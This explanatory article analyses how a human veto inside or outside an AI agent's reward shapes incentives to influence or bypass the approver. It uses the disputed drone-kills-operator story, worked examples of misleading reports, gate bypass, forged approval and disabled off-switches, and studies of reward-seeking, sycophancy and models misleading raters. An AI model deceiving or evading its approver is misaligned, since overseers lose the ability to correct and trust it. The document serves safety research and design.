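# Human veto inside or outside an AI agent's reward: effects on the incentive to influence or bypass the approver

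## What does it mean for a veto to be inside or outside the reward?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself, such as steering an aircraft or editing files on a computer. Its designers often let a person, called the approver, refuse, or veto, some of the actions it proposes. In some systems a second model takes the person's place. A veto may lower the score that the agent learns from, or it may stop the action without changing the score. The difference matters because training pushes an agent towards whatever raises its score, and in some setups the agent scores higher when the approver is misled or absent.

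The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about a drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023 as something that had happened in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton soon told the Society that he had misspoken.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* quotes at length from the Society's report of the talk. In the report's story, a drone had the job of finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites. It got points for destroying them, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes said no. So the drone killed the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed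 the communications tower that carried the operator's refusals.

In his correction, Hamilton described the story as a hypothetical from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) gives no further details of its origin. Hamilton still said the outcome was plausible enough that nobody needed to run the experiment. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed, and in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled…* (2023) he doubted that it could have happened as described. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it is a small example with a score, a human refusal and two ways round the refusal, and we can work out whether the training would produce the behaviour.

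### The drone in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent through the results of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard account, in which the agent has a policy, a rule that maps the current situation (the state) to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The action changes the environment, and a reward function assigns the step a number, the reward. For the drone, one mission is an episode. The state might include the sensor picture and the operator's latest answer, the actions might be to fire, wait or fly on, and the reward would be a point for each site destroyed.

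Training does not maximise the reward of each step separately. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later ones usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent counts only the immediate reward, and Murphy calls it myopic.

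Hamilton's story depends on the discount factor. Killing the operator destroys no missile site, so it earns no points in that step. The benefit comes entirely from later strikes that nobody refuses. Those strikes count almost in full when the discount factor is near 1 and not at all when it is 0.

It also matters when the reward is used. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high return become more probable. In deployment, the policy usually runs unchanged and no reward is needed. A penalty for vetoed actions therefore affects the policy during training and persists afterwards only as a learned tendency, whereas a mechanism that blocks actions can operate in training, in deployment or in both. Designers can cause problems by confusing the two. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the example of a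 supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but is absent afterwards. If the policy has learned to rely on the supervisor's corrections, the car may leave the road in deployment.

### Four places for a veto

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from state to state, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor. In this model, the action the policy selects is always the action executed. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

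This gives "inside" and "outside" fairly exact meanings. A veto is inside the reward if it changes $R$, and outside if it changes $P_A$ but not $R$.

The simplest way to put a veto inside is to subtract something for it. If $v(s,a)$ is 1 when the approver refuses action $a$ and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the veto penalty. Designers can also go further and compute the entire reward from the approver's judgement, which makes it an approval reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, does roughly this: people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted verdict.

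A veto outside the reward needs a gate, a mechanism that stops or replaces the action before it takes effect. One version in Langlois and Everitt's paper sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the drone's policy gives firing a probability of 0.6, waiting 0.3 and flying on 0.1. If the operator refuses the shot, the probability of waiting rises to 0.75 and that of flying on to 0.25, but the refusal itself doesn't add to or subtract from the drone's reward.

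A system can use both kinds of veto, so that refusing an action blocks it and also lowers the agent's reward. Alternatively, it can drop the separate reward, as in proposals for approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action the approver would rate highest.

| Design | Place of the veto | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Term in the reward | Lowers the reward, and so makes similar outputs rarer |
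| Military authorization rules | Gate | Stops the attack |
| Constrained reinforcement learning with a gate | Both | Adds to a cost that training must keep under a limit, and stops the action |
| Approval-directed agents | Rule of choice | Leaves the agent with some other action as the best-rated one |

Constrained reinforcement learning is a borderline case. It maximises the return while keeping a separately tracked quantity, such as the number of vetoed actions, below a set limit. That quantity is not part of $R$, but it affects training much as a penalty would, so without a gate the method belongs with the vetoes inside the reward.

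Hamilton's drone had a gate, so the operator could block a strike, but the points came from destroyed sites and a no-go subtracted none. Refusals still lowered the drone's total, because the reward depends on the action actually executed and a blocked strike destroys nothing. Suppose a mission offers ten sites at one point each, the operator refuses three, and discounting is negligible. A drone that accepts the refusals finishes with 7 points, while one that first kills the operator, and then meets no refusals, finishes with 10. If the trainers subtract 5 points for killing the operator, that plan yields only 5 and obedience becomes the better choice. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so it still yields 10.

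The trainers' fix penalized one way of getting around the gate. The agent still lost no points for a refusal itself, so this was not a veto penalty, and it did not make the gate any stronger. The War Zone asked why an attack on friendly forces would merely lose points when the designers could have blocked it entirely.

Both attacks raise the drone's score only if silence counts as permission, which conflicts with Hamilton's own description of the operator saying yes to a strike. If the drone had needed that yes, killing the operator or breaking the radio link would have ended its scoring for the rest of the mission. An attack at the outset would then earn 0 points, compared with 7 for obedience. The War Zone noticed this too, and wondered whether a drone that required human input had somehow been free to rewrite its own parameters. A simpler reading is that whoever devised the thought experiment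 assumed the drone could strike unless someone vetoed it. The incentive to attack is then real, but it comes as much from that default as from the points.

### Influence and bypass

Killing the operator and cutting the link are both forms of bypass, in which the action goes ahead without the approver's judgement taking effect. The drone could also have changed the operator's mind about the three refused sites, a route the story leaves out. If its reports had made a harmless site look threatening, the operator would have approved the strike even though the veto was working properly. This is influence, a change in what the approver believes, wants or says that makes approval more likely.

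Bypass and influence call for different defences. A gate that stays shut until the operator approves, or a radio link that the drone cannot damage, removes much of the gain from bypass but does nothing about influence. Changing the reward can replace an incentive to bypass the operator with an incentive to influence them. If the drone had earned points only for strikes the operator approved, it would have gained nothing by killing the operator, but it could have gained up to three extra points by influencing a gullible one.

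Influence in this sense includes honest persuasion. An agent that clearly explains why a site is dangerous also makes approval more likely, and most people would want it to explain this. But an approval reward by itself is the same whether the agent wins approval with a good explanation or a misleading one.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish between steering the environment towards states in which the gate constrains less and getting past the gate in the present step. Their examples of steering are hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance. Their examples for the present step are choosing actions that do not trigger a constraint and having a policy whose structure falsely appears interpretable to an overseer. This distinction differs from the one between influence and bypass. Disabling the switch is bypass, while the policy that falsely appears interpretable is influence,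 because the overseer does judge it, but wrongly. Influence and bypass are harder to tell apart when the approver is itself a model. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. This is closer to influence, though not persuasion, because the filter still produced a verdict.

### Incentives and learned motives

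Training incentivises a behaviour if it would raise the agent's return, which is the quantity training maximises, even if the agent has never tried it. People can work out on paper which behaviours the set-up incentivises, as with the ten missile sites, but this does not settle what a trained drone would do.

A policy that learns by trial and error can be reinforced for attacking the operator only if it does so at least once in simulation. This requires a simulated operator whom the drone can hit and whose death stops the refusals, which many simulators would lack. This may be part of why the experts were sceptical, although Shanahan pointed instead to the military's review process, which he thought would have caught anything of the kind.

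A policy can find such a trick without understanding it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop that when these agents behave surprisingly, it is more often because they took their directions literally or found a hack in their reward. They rarely reach some higher understanding and then turn against the controller. Scharre gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want, and it does not require the agent to have any view about its designers. Hamilton's phrase that the system "started realizing" what the operator was doing implies a mental life that is not needed to explain the behaviour in the story.

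A trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and that people are wrong to treat it as the agent's goal. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish learns routines for recognising, approaching and putting away rubbish, but on Turner's view it will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. An agent can also learn the wrong routine. In a well-known case, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. By the same reasoning, the drone might pursue missile sites, or things that look like them on radar, without representing points at all.

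There is now some evidence that large language models, by contrast, can seek reward. Unlike a drone controller trained from scratch, they have already read about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

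The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make it usually keep the promise. On questions of coding style, the checkpoints also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

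This does not quite refute Turner, whose claim was only about whether a model values approval as an end. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, and they deliberately leave open whether it values approval as an end or seeks it to protect some other aim. The difference could matter a lot to an approver, because a model that seeks approval only to protect another aim has no reason to keep satisfying an approver who can no longer affect that aim.

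Even systems that pursue reward may differ in the span of time they care about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes possible systems that would pursue the return on a single action instead of the reward for the whole episode. The two kinds would behave alike and be equally useful in typical cases, but Redwood thinks the single-action kind might be less likely to try to take over.

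## When does an agent gain by influencing or bypassing its approver?

In an example with invented numbers, a software agent maintains a company's database and proposes a quick but risky repair. Its reward is 10 if the repair goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The approver approves the repair with probability 0.6, and a gate blocks it otherwise, so an agent that simply asks has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

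The agent can also influence the approver, for instance with a report that plays down the danger. This raises the probability of approval to 0.9, but the extra work subtracts 2 points, so the expected total is 9 − 2 = 7. Or the agent can bypass the approver, which subtracts 3 points but makes the repair certain to go ahead, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. Both options give 1 point more than simply asking, even though the veto is entirely outside the reward.

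### Adding a veto penalty

Suppose the trainers now subtract 5 points for every refusal. The expected reward for simply asking falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The reward for influence falls only to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 6.5, because an influenced approver seldom refuses. The reward for bypass stays at 7, because an agent that bypasses the approver is never refused. The advantage over asking therefore grows from 1 point to 2.5 for influence and to 3 for bypass.

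The same thing happens with other numbers. Write $R$ for the value of the action, $\lambda$ for the veto penalty, $p$ and $q$ for the probability of approval without and with influence, and $c_I$ and $c_B$ for the costs of influence and bypass. Compared with simply asking, the agent gains

$$\text{influence: } (q-p)(R+\lambda) - c_I \qquad\qquad \text{bypass: } (1-p)(R+\lambda) - c_B$$

Both expressions add the penalty to the value of the action, because an agent that avoids a refusal gets the reward and also avoids the penalty. In this example, each extra point of penalty adds 0.3 to the gain from influence and 0.4 to the gain from bypass.

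But the risky repair is the only repair available to the agent in this version. Suppose the agent could also choose a slower, safe repair that is worth 6.8 and that the approver always allows.

| Agent's choice | Gate only | Gate and veto penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Risky repair, simply asking | 6 | 4 |
| Risky repair with influence | 7 | 6.5 |
| Risky repair with bypass | 7 | 7 |

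With the gate alone, the agent still gains 0.2 more by influencing or bypassing the approver than by choosing the safe repair. Adding the penalty makes influencing the approver 0.3 worse than the safe repair, but bypassing the approver is still 0.2 better.

A penalty can help by teaching an agent which actions are acceptable. If the safe repair were worth only 5, an agent that never tried influence or bypass would choose the risky repair under the gate alone and the safe one under the penalty. The penalty can also discourage influence, but only because influence sometimes fails. In the example, an influenced approver still refuses one time in ten, so any penalty above 2 makes the safe repair the better choice. If the agent could guarantee approval for the same 2 points, influence would be worth 8 regardless of the size of the penalty.

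The veto penalty never changes the value of an unpunished bypass, which is worth 7 points whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000. But the safe repair would be better if the agent lost 3.3 points by bypassing instead of 3.

Trainers could also penalise bypass. If they caught one bypass in ten, subtracting anything over 2 points each time would make bypass the worse option, because the margin here is so small. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, compares the ways an agent with a fixed goal could deal with people able to override it, and finds a limit to this approach. A harsher response does not deter an agent that has already got out of reach, but the chance of detection and the difficulty of managing without the resources that people supply do. During training the agent is still within reach, but the trainers can only penalise the bypasses they notice.

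### Where the reward and the approver disagree

The result so far depends heavily on the assumption that the repair earns 10 even in cases the approver would refuse. Suppose instead that the approver refuses exactly those repairs that would corrupt data, and that the reward counts a corrupted database as −5. Bypassing the approver is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 − 3 = 1, while asking is worth 6. The agent does better with a working veto, even though the trainers added no veto penalty.

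With the gate alone and no safe repair, the agent gains from bypassing the approver only if the refused repairs would have earned more than 7.5 on average. It gains from influencing the approver only if the extra repairs this gets through would have earned more than about 6.7. The incentive therefore comes from a gap between what the reward measures and what the approver sees. Unfortunately, designers often add an approver because they suspect such a gap.

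Clark's argument depends on a similar condition. Clark claims that an agent with almost any goal does better when people are less likely to override it, but only if the agent places no value on their interventions as corrections to its mistakes or its understanding of the goal. Clark conjectures that trained systems usually meet this condition, but concedes that the evidence is mixed.

A result from economics is more favourable to vetoes inside the reward. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats permissions as an extreme kind of reward schedule, in which every action is either allowed or ruled out. In one of its examples, a weaker AI monitors a stronger one whose preferences may differ from the human's. In one arrangement, the monitor either lets the stronger AI act or imposes a default action; in another, it picks a set of permitted actions;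 in a third, it sets rewards. How well each arrangement serves the human depends on the monitor's bias and the likely biases of the stronger AI. But if the designer chooses the right menu of reward schedules for the monitor to pick from, the stronger AI always does best by taking the action the human wants, even when the designer doesn't know the monitor's bias.

It is hard to say how much of this would hold in the database example. In the economists' example, the monitor observes the stronger AI's bias, and the stronger AI cannot act outside the rules it receives. That example therefore leaves out influencing and bypassing the approver, the two options that cause the problem in the database example.

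### Approval as the whole reward

Now suppose the agent earns 10 points for every yes and nothing for the repair itself. This example must exclude the safe repair, because it always gets a yes and would earn the full 10 points, which no other option could beat. With only the risky repair available, simply asking is worth 6 points and influencing the approver is worth 7, just as under the gate alone. But the agent no longer gains by removing the approver, because it would lose 3 points doing so and nobody would be left to say yes. The same is true of a drone rewarded only for approved strikes.

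The agent could still gain by forging approval. If it gave up 3 points to enter a false yes in the record and received 10 for it, it would end up with 7. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A forged yes is a false input, while changing the rule that turns a yes into 10 points would be tampering with the function. They also describe design principles that, used together, keep the agent from gaining by either kind of tampering.

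Protecting the record would not stop the agent from influencing the person, and the agent can gain more from that influence the longer the two work together. Suppose that winning the approver's confidence lowers the agent's reward by 20 points instead of 2, but raises the chance of approval to 0.9 for every later proposal. Each proposal then earns the agent 3 more points on average. Ignoring discounting, the agent needs at least seven proposals to gain more than the 20 points it gave up.

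Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves a result of this kind for an AI that can only give advice. In Oberman's model, the person follows the advice in some fraction of cases, and that fraction changes over time:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the fraction at time $t$, $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how much the message $m_t$ builds reliance, which is high for flattering messages, for example. The advisor earns approval in each round, and reliance built now brings more approval later, so building it becomes worthwhile once the advisor gives enough weight to later rounds. In one worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds but not when they last fifteen. The reward is the same in both cases, so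 inspecting it alone would not reveal the difference. Wiping the memory of the interaction often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

### The path through the approver

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to find such incentives without numbers. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph without loops in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, the utilities whose sum it maximises, and the rest of the situation. For a system that recommends posts, for example, the choice of post is a decision and the number of clicks is a utility. One arrow leads from the post to the user's opinions, and another from the opinions to the clicks.

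The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, such as the user's opinions, if affecting $X$ would by itself change the agent's expected utility. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

where $U$ is the total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ turned out as it would have under $d$, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to a utility.

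In the database example, the decision covers what the agent proposes and how it goes about it, and $X$ is the approver's verdict.

| Arrangement | Paths from the decision through the verdict to the reward |
|---|---|
| Gate only | Decision → verdict → repair goes ahead → reward |
| Gate and veto penalty | The same path, and also decision → verdict → penalty → reward |
| Approval as the whole reward | Decision → verdict → reward |

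A veto can therefore be outside the reward function and still lie on the path to the reward, as it did for the drone. The same test works for bypass if the diagram includes a node for whether the gate is working. When the veto is only a gate, a path runs from the agent's decision through that node to the repair and then to the reward. When approval is the whole reward, no arrow leads from the repair to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the gate. It does gain from a false entry in the record of the verdict, because that record is on a path to the reward.

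To remove the incentive to influence the approver, designers have to break the link from the agent's action to the approver's decision, break the link from that decision to the agent's reward, or cancel out the decision's effect on the reward. Some proposals cancel the effect by compensating the agent for each veto. Langlois and Everitt show that some learning algorithms do not take vetoes into account at all.

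A path shows only that an incentive is possible for some choice of numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The first two arrangements in the table both allow an incentive on the verdict, but the gain from influence is 1 point in one and 2.5 in the other before the safe repair is added to the example. The formal definition also ignores any loss the agent incurs by exerting control. If influence lost the agent 4 points under the gate alone, it would score 5 points by influencing the verdict and 6 by simply asking. The agent would still have an instrumental control incentive on the verdict, because it would benefit from a likelier yes if influence lost it no points.

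### Honest and dishonest ways to a yes

An agent's actions can also affect its reward through the verdict when it behaves well. Suppose the agent spends its 2 points on backing up the database, and the approver sees this and says yes with probability 0.9. The agent ends up with 7 points, the same as with the misleading report.

Clark separates the two cases by adding the approver's observation to the diagram. The agent's policy can affect the observation through the agent's conduct, meaning what it actually does. It may also affect the observation directly, without going through the conduct that the observation is supposed to report. Clark's test supposes that the observation is guaranteed to be truthful. If the best policy would still be worth just as much to the agent, the approver's greater willingness is trust. If the agent gains by shaping the observation independently of its conduct,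 Clark calls it capture.

The backup passes this test, since an approver who sees it accurately still says yes nine times in ten. If the approver saw the danger accurately, the misleading report would have no effect and the agent would be left with 6 − 2 = 4. As Clark notes, the diagram only classifies the dishonest route, and someone still has to establish that the route exists and benefits the agent. The test is also harder to apply when the approver can't evaluate the agent's conduct, because approval then can't be well informed even if the agent never misleads anyone.

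### Cutting the path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent to ignore any benefit it gains through a "delicate" part of its environment. A part is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's beliefs. The training calculates the return as if those beliefs were what they would have been had the agent taken some default action.

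In the database example, the calculation would use the beliefs the approver would have had without the misleading report. The chance of a yes would stay at 0.6, so influencing the approver would be worth 4 points, compared with 6 for just asking. Bypass would still be worth 7 because it doesn't depend on the approver's beliefs, so the designers would have to address it separately.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way can still change people's beliefs as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their method is safe only if such accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. It is also difficult to apply over several steps, because experiments generally cannot measure an effect along only some of the causal paths. Designers also need a causal model of the situation.

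Everitt and colleagues suggest the simpler change of rewarding their recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of real clicks. Changing the real user's opinions then no longer increases the reward. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reply that this depends on the source of the model's training data. If the model learned from users whose opinions the recommendations had already changed, its predictions include the effect of those changes. The recommender's policy then still depends on how people respond to influence, although the original diagram shows no such path. A model of an approver could have the same flaw if it learned from verdicts that people gave after reading misleading reports.

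Designers can also remove an agent's incentive to act now for the sake of later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and proves that this removes those incentives. An agent trained this way would have no reason to give up 3 points now to disable a gate that blocks a repair tomorrow. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review, since the approval for that action arrives immediately.

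### From an incentive to behaviour

As with the drone, training may never find a strategy that would increase the agent's reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated robot that a person can interrupt by pressing a button. If the person uses the button during training, the robot eventually learns by trial and error to go out of its way to disable it, earning a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the theoretical maximum. If the button is farther away, the robot takes substantially longer to discover this strategy, even though disabling the button would still increase its reward.

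A language model might arrive at the strategy by reasoning rather than by chance. In a pilot, Clark gave eight leading models a bare description of an agent with a fixed goal and people who could override it. The description said the agent saw no corrective value in being overridden. Five of the models concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely. The other three did not reach that conclusion because the description said the override was outside the agent's control.

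Clark then reworded the test to distinguish people's ability to intervene from their readiness to do so. In this second version, 60 of 79 answers reached the conclusion, and six of the eight models derived the whole argument in most of their attempts. This is evidence that current models can do the reasoning, but, as Clark also says, it doesn't show that any of them would act on it.

A strategy that an agent learns in training may not suit new circumstances. Kenton and colleagues argue that the training process, not the finished policy, is usually what adapts to incentives. Suppose that bypassing the approver loses the agent 30 points throughout training but only 3 in deployment. In the example, the agent would then gain by bypassing, but a policy that learned to ask may go on asking. Conversely, a policy that learned to mislead one approver may mislead another even when it no longer gains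 anything by doing so.

We can also ask whether a trained agent gets round the approver on purpose or by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention so that it has the same path test as the instrumental control incentive, except that the diagram must represent the agent's own beliefs about the world. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as content with a different action guaranteed to produce that outcome. For the database agent, we could guarantee approval of a truthful report and see whether the misleading reports stop. If they do, the agent was probably writing them to win approval. If they continue, they may be a habit left over from training or serve some other purpose.

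## Does training on human approval teach a model to influence people?

A model trained on human approval can learn to act on the incentive to influence its approver. Chatbots get much of their reward from human approval, and they often agree with users who are wrong. In experiments with simulated users, some models learned to lie for better ratings. It is less certain how strongly ordinary commercial training has this effect, partly because the best-known experiment on the question had serious flaws.

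### From comparisons to a chatbot

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the three stages that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has. Developers first train a language model that has learned to predict text to imitate good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and a human rater, who is the approver in this arrangement, picks the better answer in each pair.

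From these choices, the developers train a reward model, which gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer 1 point ahead should win 73% of the time, and one 2 points ahead should win 88% of the time. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

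In the third stage, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

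Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's answer probabilities differ from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a user writes that an antibiotic will cure their cold, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeable answer to the correct one 73% of the time, perhaps because many of them share the belief. The agreeable answer then scores 1 point more. After training, the model agrees with the user 54% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 76% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.25$, so a model can agree much more often than raters preferred the agreeable answer. If raters had instead preferred the correct answer 73% of the time, training with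 $\beta = 0.5$ would have cut agreement to about 5%.

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases it exactly when agreeable answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers, in a sense that depends on the strength of the training. For light training, this means that agreement scores higher on average than correction. The effect almost disappears if the starting model hardly ever agrees with the false claim, because training then has little to amplify. In their experiments, agreement often scored higher than correction, and these gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

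Raters' preferences are one source of these gaps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and others, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

All of this approval happens during training. Once the chatbot is in use, usually nobody has to approve an answer before the user reads it, and a thumbs-down comes too late to stop it. The chatbot has no approval step to bypass, so influence is the main concern. A partial exception is best-of-N, in which the model writes several answers and sends only the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward model can then reject answers before the user sees them, but it has the same bias. In the antibiotics example, choosing the best of four answers would also produce agreement 76% of the time, because an agreeable answer is chosen whenever the set contains one.

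### Misleading a rater and changing a rater

An answer can win a comparison by convincing the rater of something false, which is already a form of influence, and training rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what hurried people approve and from what the reward model predicts they will approve. Training raises this predicted approval. If confident arguments easily impress people, the reward model probably learns to score such arguments highly, and the language model then learns to write them.

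But rating single answers after the fact gives the model little incentive to change the rater in a lasting way. The raters have usually finished before reinforcement learning starts, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of how the last answer affected anyone. An answer earns no extra reward for making its reader more trusting or more dependent. In this respect the method resembles Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks, and it has the same weakness if developers keep updating the reward model with ratings from people who have grown used to the chatbot.

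The model also generally knows nothing about the rater who will judge it (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). It can exploit mistakes that many raters make, but it cannot tailor an answer to one rater's weaknesses.

Long conversations weaken both protections. If a user rates every reply, and training credits each reply with the ratings that follow it, the chatbot can gain by winning the user's favor early. The advisor in Oberman's model similarly gains by building reliance once sessions are long enough.

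With live feedback, the person who rates the chatbot is the one talking to it, so their earlier messages, and sometimes a stored memory of past chats, contain clues about what will please them. When developers retrain the model on this feedback, some of it comes from people earlier versions have already influenced.

Developers can now get ratings for every turn of a conversation with fairly little compute. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations to train simulated users that produce private thoughts about the assistant and a numerical rating after each of its replies. They used the ratings as the reward for training assistants over several turns. The results matched those from a separate judge model, with less than half the compute. This makes it more practical to train a model in a way that could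 let it gain by changing its rater, though it is not evidence of manipulation.

*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, also provides some evidence that real users and chatbots change each other during a conversation. A more sycophantic reply from the model tended to make the person's next message more sycophantic, and vice versa. People became only slightly more sycophantic, though, and the models were more sycophantic than the people.

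### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 2 family chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, either of this task or of chatbot answers in general. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote short programs and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated how the raters checked programs in a pilot.

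In the main study, 35 experienced readers judged answers to questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who could program judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
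|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters did not seem to be trying less hard, as they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. When they trained models on correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

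*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports problems in the code behind what had looked like a clear demonstration that standard practice teaches models to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had wanted to build on the work, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage at all, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. In their rerun, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

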